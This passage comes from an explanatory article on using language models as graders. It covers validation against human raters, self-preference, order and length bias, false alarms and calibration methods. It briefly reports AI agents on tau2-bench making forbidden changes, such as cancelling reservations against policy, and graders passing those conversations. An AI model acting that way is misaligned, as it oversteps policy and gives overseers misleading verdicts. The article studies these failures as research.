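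This affects the choice of grader because graders and people may settle such cases differently. Two graders that accept the same answers as reasonable can get different agreement figures just because one picks "yes" more often when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues instead compare the share of people who accept each answer with the share of the grader's runs that accept it, and average the squared differences.

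Guerdan and colleagues tested this approach on tasks such as rating toxicity, factual consistency and fluency. For each way of measuring agreement, they picked the grader that scored best and checked how well it could decide which texts to filter out and estimate how many texts have some property. In the final version, which covers 11 tasks and nine commercial models, they report that standard validation picked graders that performed up to 31% worse than those picked with response sets.

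An earlier version, with eight models, used toxicity as the example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small ranked seventh, but Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

The 31% is a worst case that depends on simulated human data. The existing datasets contain only forced choices, so the researchers did not know which other answers people would have accepted. They assumed a range of rates, based on the graders' own behavior, at which someone who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. When the assumed rate was low, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets. That measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human shares to the grader's, a building block of the Jensen-Shannon measure. Counting matching answers did worse.

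Rating a whole dataset again may not be necessary. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for all of them. Listing every acceptable answer takes raters more effort, though, and the method needs a fixed list of answers, so it doesn't apply directly to G-Eval's fractional scores.

### The same grader with two panels

All these methods take the choice of raters as given. Narayanan tested how much that choice matters by comparing one set of grader scores with the ratings of SummEval's experts and, separately, with those of its crowdworkers. The grader was Qwen2.5-32B with probability-weighted scores. These are the Pearson correlations:

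| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader and experts | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.433 | 0.594 |
| Grader and crowdworkers | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.073 |
| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.627 | 0.628 | 0.618 | 0.613 |

This grader would seem moderately good to someone who validated it against the experts, but useless to someone who used the crowdworkers. Its correlations with the two panels differed by at least 0.405 on every criterion, and the 95% confidence intervals for the differences were well above zero.

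Noise in the ratings can't explain the gap. For coherence, the reliability of the crowdworkers' average is 0.83, slightly higher than the experts' 0.79. Correcting for noise raises the grader's correlation with the crowdworkers only from 0.030 to 0.033. The high reliability shows that the crowdworkers agreed with one another, but not that they were judging coherence.

The experts' average predicts the crowdworkers' ratings about as badly as the grader does, so the grader's weakness doesn't explain its low agreement with the crowdworkers either. Narayanan also ran six models of increasing size, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their average correlation with the experts rose from 0.133 to 0.550, though not steadily, while their correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.019 and 0.053.

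### What were the crowdworkers rating?

To find out, Narayanan calculated how much of the variation in each set of scores was due to which system wrote the summary, and how much was due to which article it summarized. The statistic, $\eta^2$, is the share of the variance that lies between groups. These are the ranges over the four criteria:

| | Variance between systems | Variance between articles |
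|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.18–0.34 | 0.05–0.23 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.006–0.012 | 0.11–0.16 |
| Grader | 0.32–0.45 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Expected by chance | 0.009 | 0.062 |

The crowdworkers' ratings give no detectable information about which system wrote a summary. This makes them a poor target for a dataset meant to compare summarization systems, however reliable they are. Checking for this takes little effort and can reveal a problem that measuring reliability would not. But ratings that pass the check may still be bad, because raters can also distinguish systems by something irrelevant, such as length.

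Fabbri and colleagues suspected that crowdworkers had let their overall impression of a summary affect all four ratings. For example, one summary ended a sentence with "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowdworkers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. If that were the whole explanation, the crowdworkers' overall ratings should still follow the experts', but Narayanan found a correlation of only 0.068 between the two. Summary length didn't explain the crowdworkers' ratings either.

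About 83% of the variance in the crowdworkers' average ratings is consistent between raters, but differences between articles account for at most 16% of the variance and differences between systems for about 1%. That leaves about two-thirds of the variance, which must reflect differences between summaries of the same article. It is also odd that the crowdworkers agreed on these differences but rated the 16 systems almost the same on average, since the systems vary widely in quality.

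An error in the released data could produce this pattern. If each article's crowd ratings were listed against the wrong summaries, the raters would still agree with one another and the differences between articles would remain, but the differences between systems would disappear. This is only a guess. Narayanan checked the copy of the data by reproducing published alpha values, but such a mix-up would not change alpha. Comparing some of the ratings with the original crowdworkers' submissions would show whether it happened.

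Even without an error of this kind, the result comes from only one dataset, one family of models and one prompt template. The panels also differed in procedure as well as in who the raters were, since only the experts had a second round. Narayanan therefore doesn't conclude that crowdworkers are bad raters, or that the experts are right. The test is difficult to repeat elsewhere because, of the 13 resources Narayanan examined, only SummEval had two identifiable panels, ratings of the same individual texts by both, and the other information required for the test.

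### Professional translators and crowdworkers

An earlier study of machine translation had better controls. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-rate translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. The translators marked every error in context, and the researchers added up penalties of 1 point for most minor errors, 5 for a major error and 25 for a sentence too garbled to analyze.

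They also had crowdworkers and other professionals rate the same translations on a common scale of 0 to 6, which helps to separate the effect of the raters from the effect of the method. Here are the ranks of two translations written by people, among ten sets of translations for each language pair (nine in the WMT ranking for Chinese to English):

| | WMT 2020 | Crowdworkers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, marking errors |
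|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free German version of an English text | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| English version of a Chinese text | 9th | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation with both methods, but the crowdworkers did not, even when they used the same scale as the professionals. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. The comparison is imperfect because the crowd ranking was noisier, with only one crowdworker rating per sentence compared with three professional ratings.

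Most automatic metrics agreed with the professionals' error-based ranking of machine systems better than the WMT human ratings did. This is similar to what Narayanan found, but it doesn't mean that the metrics could replace professionals, because they didn't rank the human translations best, as the professionals did. When the researchers included those translations, the metrics' average Kendall's tau with the professionals' ranking fell from 0.637 to 0.123 for English to German, and from 0.443 to 0.159 for Chinese to English.

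Bavaresco and colleagues found that every model's scores on the graded datasets they tested correlated better with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. They suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up. But the two groups rated different datasets, so differences between the tasks could also explain the result.

### Should a grader reproduce disagreement?

One view is that disagreement is noise. Raters get tired, misread texts and use the scale inconsistently, and averaging several ratings removes much of this noise. The ceiling depends on this view, because it treats every departure from the average as error. The other view, often called perspectivism, is that disagreement can carry information about the text or its readers, and that a grader should reproduce it. For example, if half of a joke's readers rate it 1 and half rate it 5, the average is 3,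 a rating that no reader gave.

The noise view is more convincing for a criterion such as factual consistency. Whether an article supports a statement is usually a matter of fact, so a rater who overlooks an error has made a mistake, and a grader that reproduced such mistakes would be less accurate. The perspectivist view is stronger for engagingness or offensiveness, because people can read a text equally carefully and still react differently. Raters can also disagree because the instructions are unclear, in which case defining the criterion better may help more than averaging the ratings or modeling their spread.

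Having the same people rate the same texts again some weeks later can test whether disagreement in a dataset comes from random errors or real differences of opinion. Random errors should mostly change, while real differences should persist. A few ratings per text can't show this, because raters may agree by chance even on a text that divides people. If people are split evenly between two scores, three raters will all give the same score a quarter of the time.

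The grader's purpose also matters. Someone comparing two translation systems mainly needs the average opinion of suitable raters and can treat most disagreement as noise. A moderator may need to know that a comment would offend one reader in five, which an average doesn't show.

However, averaging can't fix a badly chosen panel. More raters like SummEval's crowdworkers would have made the average more precise, but its correlation with the experts' ratings would have stayed close to zero.

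Publishing each person's ratings, along with the rater's group, lets later users choose between these approaches, but many datasets don't allow this. Narayanan notes that HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of rated chatbot answers, include only the three most similar ratings out of as many as five. This makes the raters look more reliable than they were and removes much of the disagreement that a perspectivist would want a grader to learn.

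## Where do automatic scores differ systematically from human ones?

Liu and colleagues found that G-Eval, running on GPT-4, gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores than human-written ones, even where people preferred the human ones. The summaries came from an earlier study in which freelance writers summarized news articles and other people compared their summaries with GPT-3.5's. Liu and colleagues grouped the pairs by whether people had preferred the human summary, preferred GPT-3.5's, or found the two equally good. GPT-3.5's summaries had the higher average in all three groups, though the gaps were small, since all six averages lay between 3.75 and 4.

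Liu and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that summaries by good writers and good systems are hard to judge, and human raters agreed little on which they preferred (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07). The other is that the model may use the same criteria for a good summary when it writes and when it grades.

The low alpha is more a weakness of the test than an explanation of its result. If the summaries were simply hard to judge, the grader should make errors in both directions, not consistently score GPT-3.5's higher. But if people barely agreed on which summary was better, the three groups may hardly differ in quality. An unbiased grader could then score GPT-3.5's summaries higher in every group if they were slightly better overall. The test also included no other company's model, so it can't distinguish a preference for related models from a preference for machine-written text in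 general.

### Random error and bias

Random error varies from run to run or text to text, and it shrinks when scores are averaged. Bias pushes scores in the same direction for some kind of text, such as long answers or the grader's own. If $b$ is the bias and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random error, the expected squared error of an average of $n$ scores is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

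If a grader has a bias of 0.3 points and a random error of 0.5, a single score is typically off by 0.58. Averaging 25 scores reduces the typical error to 0.32, but averaging more can't reduce it below 0.3.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to the same 500 prompts, then repeated the run with nothing changed. The outcome differed on 21.2% of the prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point because most of the changes cancelled out. Changing the instructions to ask for a verdict without reasoning, and dropping several other instructions, lowered the overall score by 4.09 points, a gap that more prompts would not have closed.

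Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict also reduces random error. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the majority verdict matched the 50-run verdict with 95% probability after an average of 11 runs. But the 50-run verdict can still be wrong, because repetition doesn't remove the grader's bias. If a grader picks the better of two answers 40% of the time, a majority of 11 runs picks it only 25% of the time.

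### Do graders favor their own writing?

A model that usually prefers its own answers may do so because they are better, so researchers need an independent measure of quality to measure self-preference. Recent studies have used several.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings. Nine models answered 596 prompts and graded all the answers, and three trained people rated each answer on the same six criteria. Leaving out the terms for related models and for differences between criteria, the analysis fits this equation for each grader:

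$$\text{grader's score} = a + b \times \text{human rating} + c \times \text{own} + \text{error}$$

Here "own" is 1 if the grader wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so $c$ is how much higher a grader scores an answer for being its own. $c$ was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, near zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B. The effect was small, around 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1, but it was about as large as the score difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could change which of them ranked higher.

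The human ratings were noisy, with an average alpha of 0.28. If they understated the quality of a model's answers, some of that quality would be mistaken for self-preference. The results were similar when scores from an unrelated family of models replaced the human ratings, so this error is less likely to explain all of the measured self-preference.

A program can check some criteria without a human rater, such as whether an answer follows the instruction "no commas" or whether computer code passes its tests. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses both kinds to measure whether graders favor their own answers. For criteria that an answer had failed, it divides the rate at which a grader wrongly passed its own answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On the instructions, the ratio was above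 1 for 11 of 12 graders, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On the code tests, the ratio for GPT-5 was 20.

GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, and a ratio can be very large when both error rates are low. The problems GPT-5 fails to solve are also probably mostly hard ones, where it is more likely to misjudge any answer, while weaker models fail on easy ones too. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but the ratio does not control for it.

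Another approach is to compare answers of equal quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate answers from 20 other models on a scale up to 10, and treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. They measured how much more often each of the 20 models chose its own answer from such pairs than other models' choices would predict. More capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more biased. However, GPT-5's and Gemini's scores differed by 0.54 points on average, so some of the "equal" pairs probably weren't equal.

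Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give the strongest reason to doubt large estimates of self-preference. They measured the probability that a grader chose its own answer when a rival's was better. They then replaced the grader's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's. If the grader chose the replacement just as often, it was having trouble with the question, not favoring itself.

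| Grader and task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Difference from other models' worse answers, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| GPT-4, XSum summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 42.4% | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice questions | 65.4% | +23.3 |

After this correction, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons. It persisted in some settings, and larger models tended to show more of it, though some of these results rest on few cases (20 for Qwen2.5 72B on mathematics).

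The negative values for GPT-4 mean that it chose other models' worse summaries more often than its own. A preference for its own writing is therefore a poor explanation for the G-Eval result. But the replacement summaries also came from models, so GPT-4 may still prefer machine-written summaries to human ones.

Self-preference therefore seems to be real but much smaller than the early studies suggested. It matters most when a model grades a close contest that includes itself or a related model.

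### Length, order and crowded scores

LLM graders often give longer answers higher scores, but this is a bias only if the extra length doesn't make the answers better. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that their graders' scores rose with length. The association effectively disappeared once they accounted for the human ratings, because people had also rated the longer answers higher. People and LLM graders could still share a length bias.

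A grader that compares two answers may also favor one position. Suppose it picks the first answer in 60% of evenly matched pairs. If system A's answer always comes first, A wins 60% of those pairs because of its position. If a coin toss decides the order, each system wins half the time on average, and the bias becomes random error. Pombal and colleagues instead ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the winner changed.

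Early LLM graders had a large order bias. Zheng and colleagues tested for it in 2023 with pairs of similar answers written by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs and chose whichever answer came first for another 30%.

Automatic scores can also cluster on a few values, as Liu and colleagues noticed on some tasks. In the experiment by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, the average score a grader gave a model's answers was mostly between 0.90 and 1. This range is so narrow that a self-preference of 0.02 could change the order of good and very good systems. The clustering was partly due to the answers, since human ratings clustered too. All three human raters gave the same rating 81% of the time, even though their alpha was low.

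### How the gap varies by task

In 2024, Bavaresco and colleagues found that agreement between graders and people varied widely across 20 datasets, and newer graders show the same pattern. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reviewed 134 studies, some of which reported how closely a grader matched medical experts:

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 13 | 66–96% | 83% |
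| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

Agreement tended to be higher on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. It was 89% for checking 13,290 individual statements about patients' hospital stays and 73% for rating mental-health counseling. The medians may overstate agreement, because researchers have more reason to publish results for a grader that agrees with experts than for one that doesn't.

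A small change to the task can also greatly reduce agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with people when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts. Some of that drop could come from a different mix of right and wrong items, which affects kappa. But altered concepts resemble the errors that such a grader is supposed to catch, and the high agreement on the original concepts did not predict the low agreement on the altered ones.

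Measured agreement also depends on the choice of human reference. One grader in the review matched at least one expert 83% of the time, but matched the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Matching any one of several experts is much easier, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Different studies use different graders, raters and scales, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the task. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, kept these the same across five kinds of question. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and so did two small open-weight models. These are the Pearson correlations with the average human score:

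| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.592 | 0.678 |
| Instruction following | 0.462 | 0.154 |
| Mathematics | 0.026 | 0.506 |
| Reasoning | 0.076 | 0.130 |
| Writing | 0.156 | 0.132 |

With only 60 answers of each kind, small differences mean little. But the gap on mathematics is large, and Llama's results on factual questions gave no indication of it. Both graders did poorly on writing, the category closest to the tasks G-Eval was designed for.

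### Repeatable scores can still be wrong

Tiwari ran each grader three times on every answer. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen for 92.3%, but their overall correlations with human scores were only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively. Llama was more repeatable but less accurate, and it scored answers 23 points too high on average, compared with 9.5 points for Qwen.

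Averaging more runs would hardly help, because the scores barely changed between runs. Subtracting 23 points from all of Llama's scores would bring them closer to the human scores but leave the correlation at 0.275. Length wasn't the main problem either, since controlling for it changed the correlations only to 0.265 and 0.364.

Noisy human ratings can't explain the gap either, because the correlation between two people's scores averaged 0.967. That is unusually high for ratings of open-ended answers. It may be because a very small model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, wrote all the answers, and many may have been obviously bad. The results therefore don't show how well these graders would score stronger answers.

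Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, found a similar gap on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle simulated customers' requests to an airline or a shop. An agent can look up and change customer records but must follow a written policy. The benchmark scores each conversation by comparing the final records and the agent's actions with the correct ones. Im also had GPT-4.1 mini read the transcripts and decide whether each agent had succeeded.

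Across 2,160 conversations, GPT-4.1 mini repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but it matched the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%:

| | Benchmark passes | Benchmark fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 1,136 | 929 |
| Grader fails | 17 | 78 |

The grader passed almost every conversation, including 92% of those the benchmark failed. Its percentages for agreement with itself and with the benchmark are therefore less informative than they look. A program that passed every conversation would agree with itself 100% of the time and with the benchmark 53% of the time. One that passed conversations at random, at the same rate as the grader, would repeat its verdict about 90% of the time. Corrected for chance, the grader's agreement with the benchmark is a kappa of just 0.07.

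The benchmark can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague labeled 120 of the conversations by hand, without seeing the automatic verdicts. They weighted the results to represent all 2,160. On whether the agent had handled the request correctly, the benchmark matched the human labels 82% of the time and the grader 58%. Passing every conversation would have matched them 57% of the time. The grader was too lenient, wrongly passing 39.9% of all conversations and wrongly failing 1.8%.

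In 11 of the labeled conversations, the agent made a change it should not have made, such as cancelling a reservation against policy. The grader passed all 11, with or without the policy in its prompt. A customer who gets a forbidden cancellation may be happy, so the transcript can read like a success. The strongest model Im tried passed six of the 11 without the policy in its prompt. With the policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the conversations that people had judged correct.

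A simple rule caught all 11 cases without using a language model. It checked whether the agent's action matched the task, based only on whether the task called for a change to the records and whether the agent made one. The result is unsurprising, because an uncalled-for change was part of the definition of these cases. The rule also requires someone to specify in advance which requests call for a change, and it doesn't check whether an expected change was the right one.

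### False alarms when failures are rare

A grader that passes too much misses failures. One that fails too much can be just as hard to use, especially when real failures are rare. The precision of its flags is the share that point to real failures. If $\pi$ is the share of texts that are real failures (the prevalence), $d$ is the share of those that the grader catches, and $f$ is the share of good texts that it wrongly flags, then

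$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose one text in 1,000 is a failure, and a grader catches every failure but wrongly flags 1% of the good texts. Out of 100,000 texts, it flags all 100 failures and 999 good texts. Only about 9% of the texts it flags are failures (its precision), although 99% of its verdicts are correct.

The same arithmetic affects graders even when failures are fairly common. In *ShellBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on everyday tasks, people checked a sample of an LLM grader's verdicts on single criteria. The grader wrongly passed 12 of 76 failures (16%) and wrongly failed 16 of 202 successes (8%), so its error rate was higher on failures. Yet people confirmed 94% of its passes and only 80% of its fails, because the sample contained many more successes than failures.

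*HALLMARK* (2026) gives a more extreme example, with programs that look for invented references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are invented, about one in every six to ten flags from the best programs is correct. The most aggressive programs catch at least 87% of the invented references, but fewer than one in 35 of their flags is correct. To be wrong that often, a program that catches 87% would have to flag about 60% of the genuine references. A test set with equal numbers of genuine and invented references would make such a program look far more useful than it is.

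MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses automatic graders to check its products' output for failures such as unsafe advice, false claims or excessive praise. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms from these graders took up the time of the analysts who reviewed the flags. In six months, the graders made 2.5 million checks and reported 140,000 failures, but a second language model did not confirm 94% of those failures. An upgrade to the model behind the factual-accuracy grader once cut the pass rate from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products had not become less accurate.

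The team changed 21 graders in three ways. Most of them now report a failure only if several runs all agree, some use a different model, and many have stricter definitions of what counts as a failure. Rohlfs and colleagues compared the old and new versions on 2,482 artificial test cases:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 49% |

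The 21 graders gave about 52,000 verdicts on 2,482 cases. The 43 real failures are about 0.08% of those verdicts, close to the one in 1,000 in the example above. The false-alarm rate fell from 7.6% to 0.09%, and about half the flags were worth an analyst's time only at that lower rate.

Requiring several runs to agree works well against random false alarms. If a grader wrongly flags a text in 10% of runs, and the runs are independent, three runs all flag it only 0.1% of the time. But if the grader misreads the text the same way every time, all three runs will flag it. The rule also misses some real failures. If the grader catches a failure in 90% of runs, three independent runs all flag it only 73% of the time.

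The new graders caught all 570 cases in a separate set of severe failures, while the earlier graders caught between 73% and 100%, depending on the grader. These cases were deliberately obvious, so the result is little evidence of how well the new graders catch milder failures. Nobody checked all the unflagged test cases, so the number of failures the graders missed is unknown.

The rise in precision is probably somewhat overstated. The team chose the new settings using the same 2,482 cases, so the graders may do worse on new cases. People checked all 88 later flags by hand, but fixed rules decided some of the earlier 4,002. Still, neither problem is likely to explain the drop from 3,978 false alarms to 45.

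## How can a grader be fitted to human ratings?

A developer who has human ratings for a few dozen texts can use them to correct a grader as well as to test it. Some corrections change only the scores, while others can also change how the texts rank.

### Rescaling the scores

Suppose a grader gives four texts 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5, and people give them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is 1, but the grader's scores are 1.25 points too high on average. Replacing each score with 2 × score − 5 makes the grader's scores equal the human ratings and leaves the correlation at 1.

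Least-squares regression finds this line from the rated texts:

$$\text{slope} = r\,\frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_g} \qquad \text{intercept} = \bar{h} - \text{slope} \times \bar{g}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ and $\bar{g}$ are the average human and grader scores, $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_g$ are their standard deviations, and $r$ is Pearson's correlation. In the example, the human ratings are twice as spread out as the grader's scores, so the slope is 2 and the intercept is 2.5 − 2 × 3.75 = −5.

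Real correlations are lower, so the fitted line is flatter. If $r$ were 0.5 with the same averages and spreads, the slope would be 1, and a score of 4.5 would become 3.25. An editor with a pass mark of 4 would reject everything. Keeping the slope at 2 would preserve the spread of the human ratings, but the average squared error would be a third larger than with a slope of 1.

Neither line changes the order of the texts. An increasing map can bring the grader's scores closer to human ratings, but if the grader scores a bad summary above a good one, the bad one will still be ahead after the mapping.

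In *Aligning with Human Judgement*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried a correction that makes a grader use each score about as often as people do. The correction multiplies the grader's probability for each score by how often people give that score, divides by how often the grader gives it, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a grader assigns a probability of 0.4 to a score of 3 and 0.6 to a score of 4, but in general it gives 3s half as often as people do and 4s twice as often. The corrected probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the weighted score drops from 3.6 to 3.27.

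On HANNA, a set of rated stories, this reduced the average error for coherence from 1.62 to 1.16 points, but on SummEval it raised the error from 0.78 to 0.86. Matching how often humans give each score doesn't help much if the grader gives those scores to the wrong texts.

### Rewriting the criterion

Changing the order requires new information, and one place to put it is the prompt. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) described a way to do this in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*:

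1. give a language model some texts with their human scores, and have it write a criterion that would explain them;
2. repeat this with different samples to get many drafts;
3. grade the rated texts with each draft, and keep the drafts whose scores follow the human ones best;
4. give the model the texts on which the grader and people still disagree, have it revise the criterion, and test again.

The reported correlations with expert ratings were significantly higher on several datasets. Revising a criterion using cases where the grader and human raters disagree could fix a flaw like the one in G-Eval's coherence steps, which also check for missing key points. Those cases would include well-organized but incomplete summaries, and the revised criterion could include an instruction to ignore missing content.

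Anyone can read and question a rewritten criterion, unlike a set of regression weights. This is important because fitting a criterion to human ratings copies the raters' habits along with their standards. If the raters tended to favor long summaries, a criterion that rewards detail will match their scores better, whether or not detail was supposed to count.

### A weight for each system

SLMEval, the method that did much better than G-Eval on the to-do list app, uses human preferences to learn one weight for each system being ranked, rather than mapping each score to a new one. If people prefer system A's messages to B's 60% of the time, A's weight must be at least 1.5 times B's. Among the weights that meet these conditions, Daynauth and colleagues choose the most even set, the one with the highest entropy. The grader then scores two messages from 1 to 10, SLMEval multiplies each score by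 its system's weight, and the system with the higher product wins.

With weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, A ranks above B even if the grader gives A a 7 and B an 8, because 0.6 × 7 is 4.2 and 0.4 × 8 is 3.2. The weights can correct the ranking, but the correction comes from the human preferences. If the grader gave every message the same score, SLMEval would still rank the systems by their weights.

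SLMEval's large gain on task recommendations is therefore weak evidence that the adjusted scores are good. Each task had 11 systems and 360 human comparisons, or between six and seven for each pair of systems. Daynauth and colleagues also don't describe using separate comparisons to set the weights and to produce the final human ranking. A new system has no weight until people have compared its messages with those from other systems.

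### Combining several metrics

Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, use human ratings to decide which qualities to measure and how much each should count. Their method has four steps:

1. **generate:** a language model writes 17 graders for the task, most of them covering a single criterion or a detailed rubric;
2. **retrieve:** a search program and a language model pick the most relevant of these and of 48 existing metrics;
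3. **regress:** a regression on the human ratings gives each metric a weight, keeps the metrics with the largest weights and fits them again;
4. **report:** the software lists the chosen metrics with their weights and correlations.

The third step uses partial least squares with one component. Once the metrics are on a common scale, each metric's weight is proportional to its own correlation with the human ratings. For example, correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0 give weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0. These weights are fairly stable even with fewer than 100 ratings. But two nearly identical metrics both get full weight, so whatever they measure counts twice.

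These are the Kendall correlations with human feedback, with each model used as a plain grader and within AutoMetrics:

| | Best existing metric | GPT-4o mini: alone, AutoMetrics | Qwen3-32B: alone, AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.246 | 0.272, 0.321 | 0.294, 0.316 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.327 | 0.259, 0.324 | 0.334, 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.193 | 0.161, 0.334 | 0.272, 0.382 |
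| Code suggestions | 0.138 | 0.069, 0.160 | 0.025, 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 0.074 | 0.199, −0.034 | 0.276, 0.365 |

AutoMetrics beat the plain grader in nine of ten cases. The exception was GPT-4o mini on travel plans, where the correlation was negative. Both travel results are uncertain because that dataset has only 72 items. Ryan and colleagues nevertheless call their method the best option whatever the dataset or model. Their headline gain of 33.4% on product descriptions also doesn't match the table, where the increase from 0.272 to 0.382 is 40%.

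### Comparing texts instead of scoring them

Liu, Zhou and colleagues concluded from their failed correction that graders and people apply different standards when they give scores, and that the difference might be smaller when they compare two texts. Their method, PairS, needs no human ratings at all. It ranks texts the way a computer sorts a list:

1. compare the texts in pairs, which produces many short ranked lists;
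2. merge two lists by repeatedly comparing their top remaining texts and moving the winner to a new list;
3. keep merging until one list is left.

For 16 summaries, this takes at most 49 comparisons instead of 120. It assumes that if the grader ranks A above B and B above C, it would also rank A above C. Graders sometimes break this rule, so when a comparison is uncertain, PairS keeps both possible orders. At the end, it picks the ranking whose neighboring pairs have the highest combined probability.

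The Spearman correlations on SummEval were:

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, G-Eval | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, PairS | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, G-Eval | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, PairS | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

Agreement with human ratings of consistency hardly changed, probably because people gave 86.7% of the summaries a 5, which left few real differences to find. Small models improved less reliably. With Mistral 7B, PairS did worse than G-Eval on consistency and on two of the three criteria for stories.

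A few human ratings could show how good the ranked texts are. For large collections, PairS ranks a sample of about 100 texts and then places each new text among them using about seven comparisons. If people had rated the sample, the ratings of the new text's neighbors would also provide an approximate score for it.

### Nine graders, two votes

Another common remedy is to use a panel of graders and take the majority verdict or the average score. This works well if they make different mistakes. If their mistakes have an average correlation of $\bar{\varphi}$, a panel of $k$ graders is worth roughly this many independent ones:

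$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\varphi}}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions from MNLI, a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine graders were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar graders would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391 = 2.6.

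All nine graders were wrong on 51 of the questions. If their mistakes had been independent, this would have happened less than once. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Finding the best member takes human ratings, but using them this way seems better than adding a tenth grader to the panel.

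Choosing models from different companies does not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared over 350 models and found that the larger, more accurate ones had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (2026) found the same problem in newer models. Up to eight LLM reviewers scored 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. One LLM reviewer agreed with a human reviewer about as well as another human did, but all eight together were only as good as 2.4 to 3.0 humans. The LLMs' errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors. None of the six remedies tested, including using more varied models and discouraging conformity, both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

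A majority vote can't correct a bias that most of the models share. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, AICET, a research center at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models check feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The models accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback, and majority voting helped only marginally. The researchers proposed rejecting feedback even if only a minority of the models reject it.

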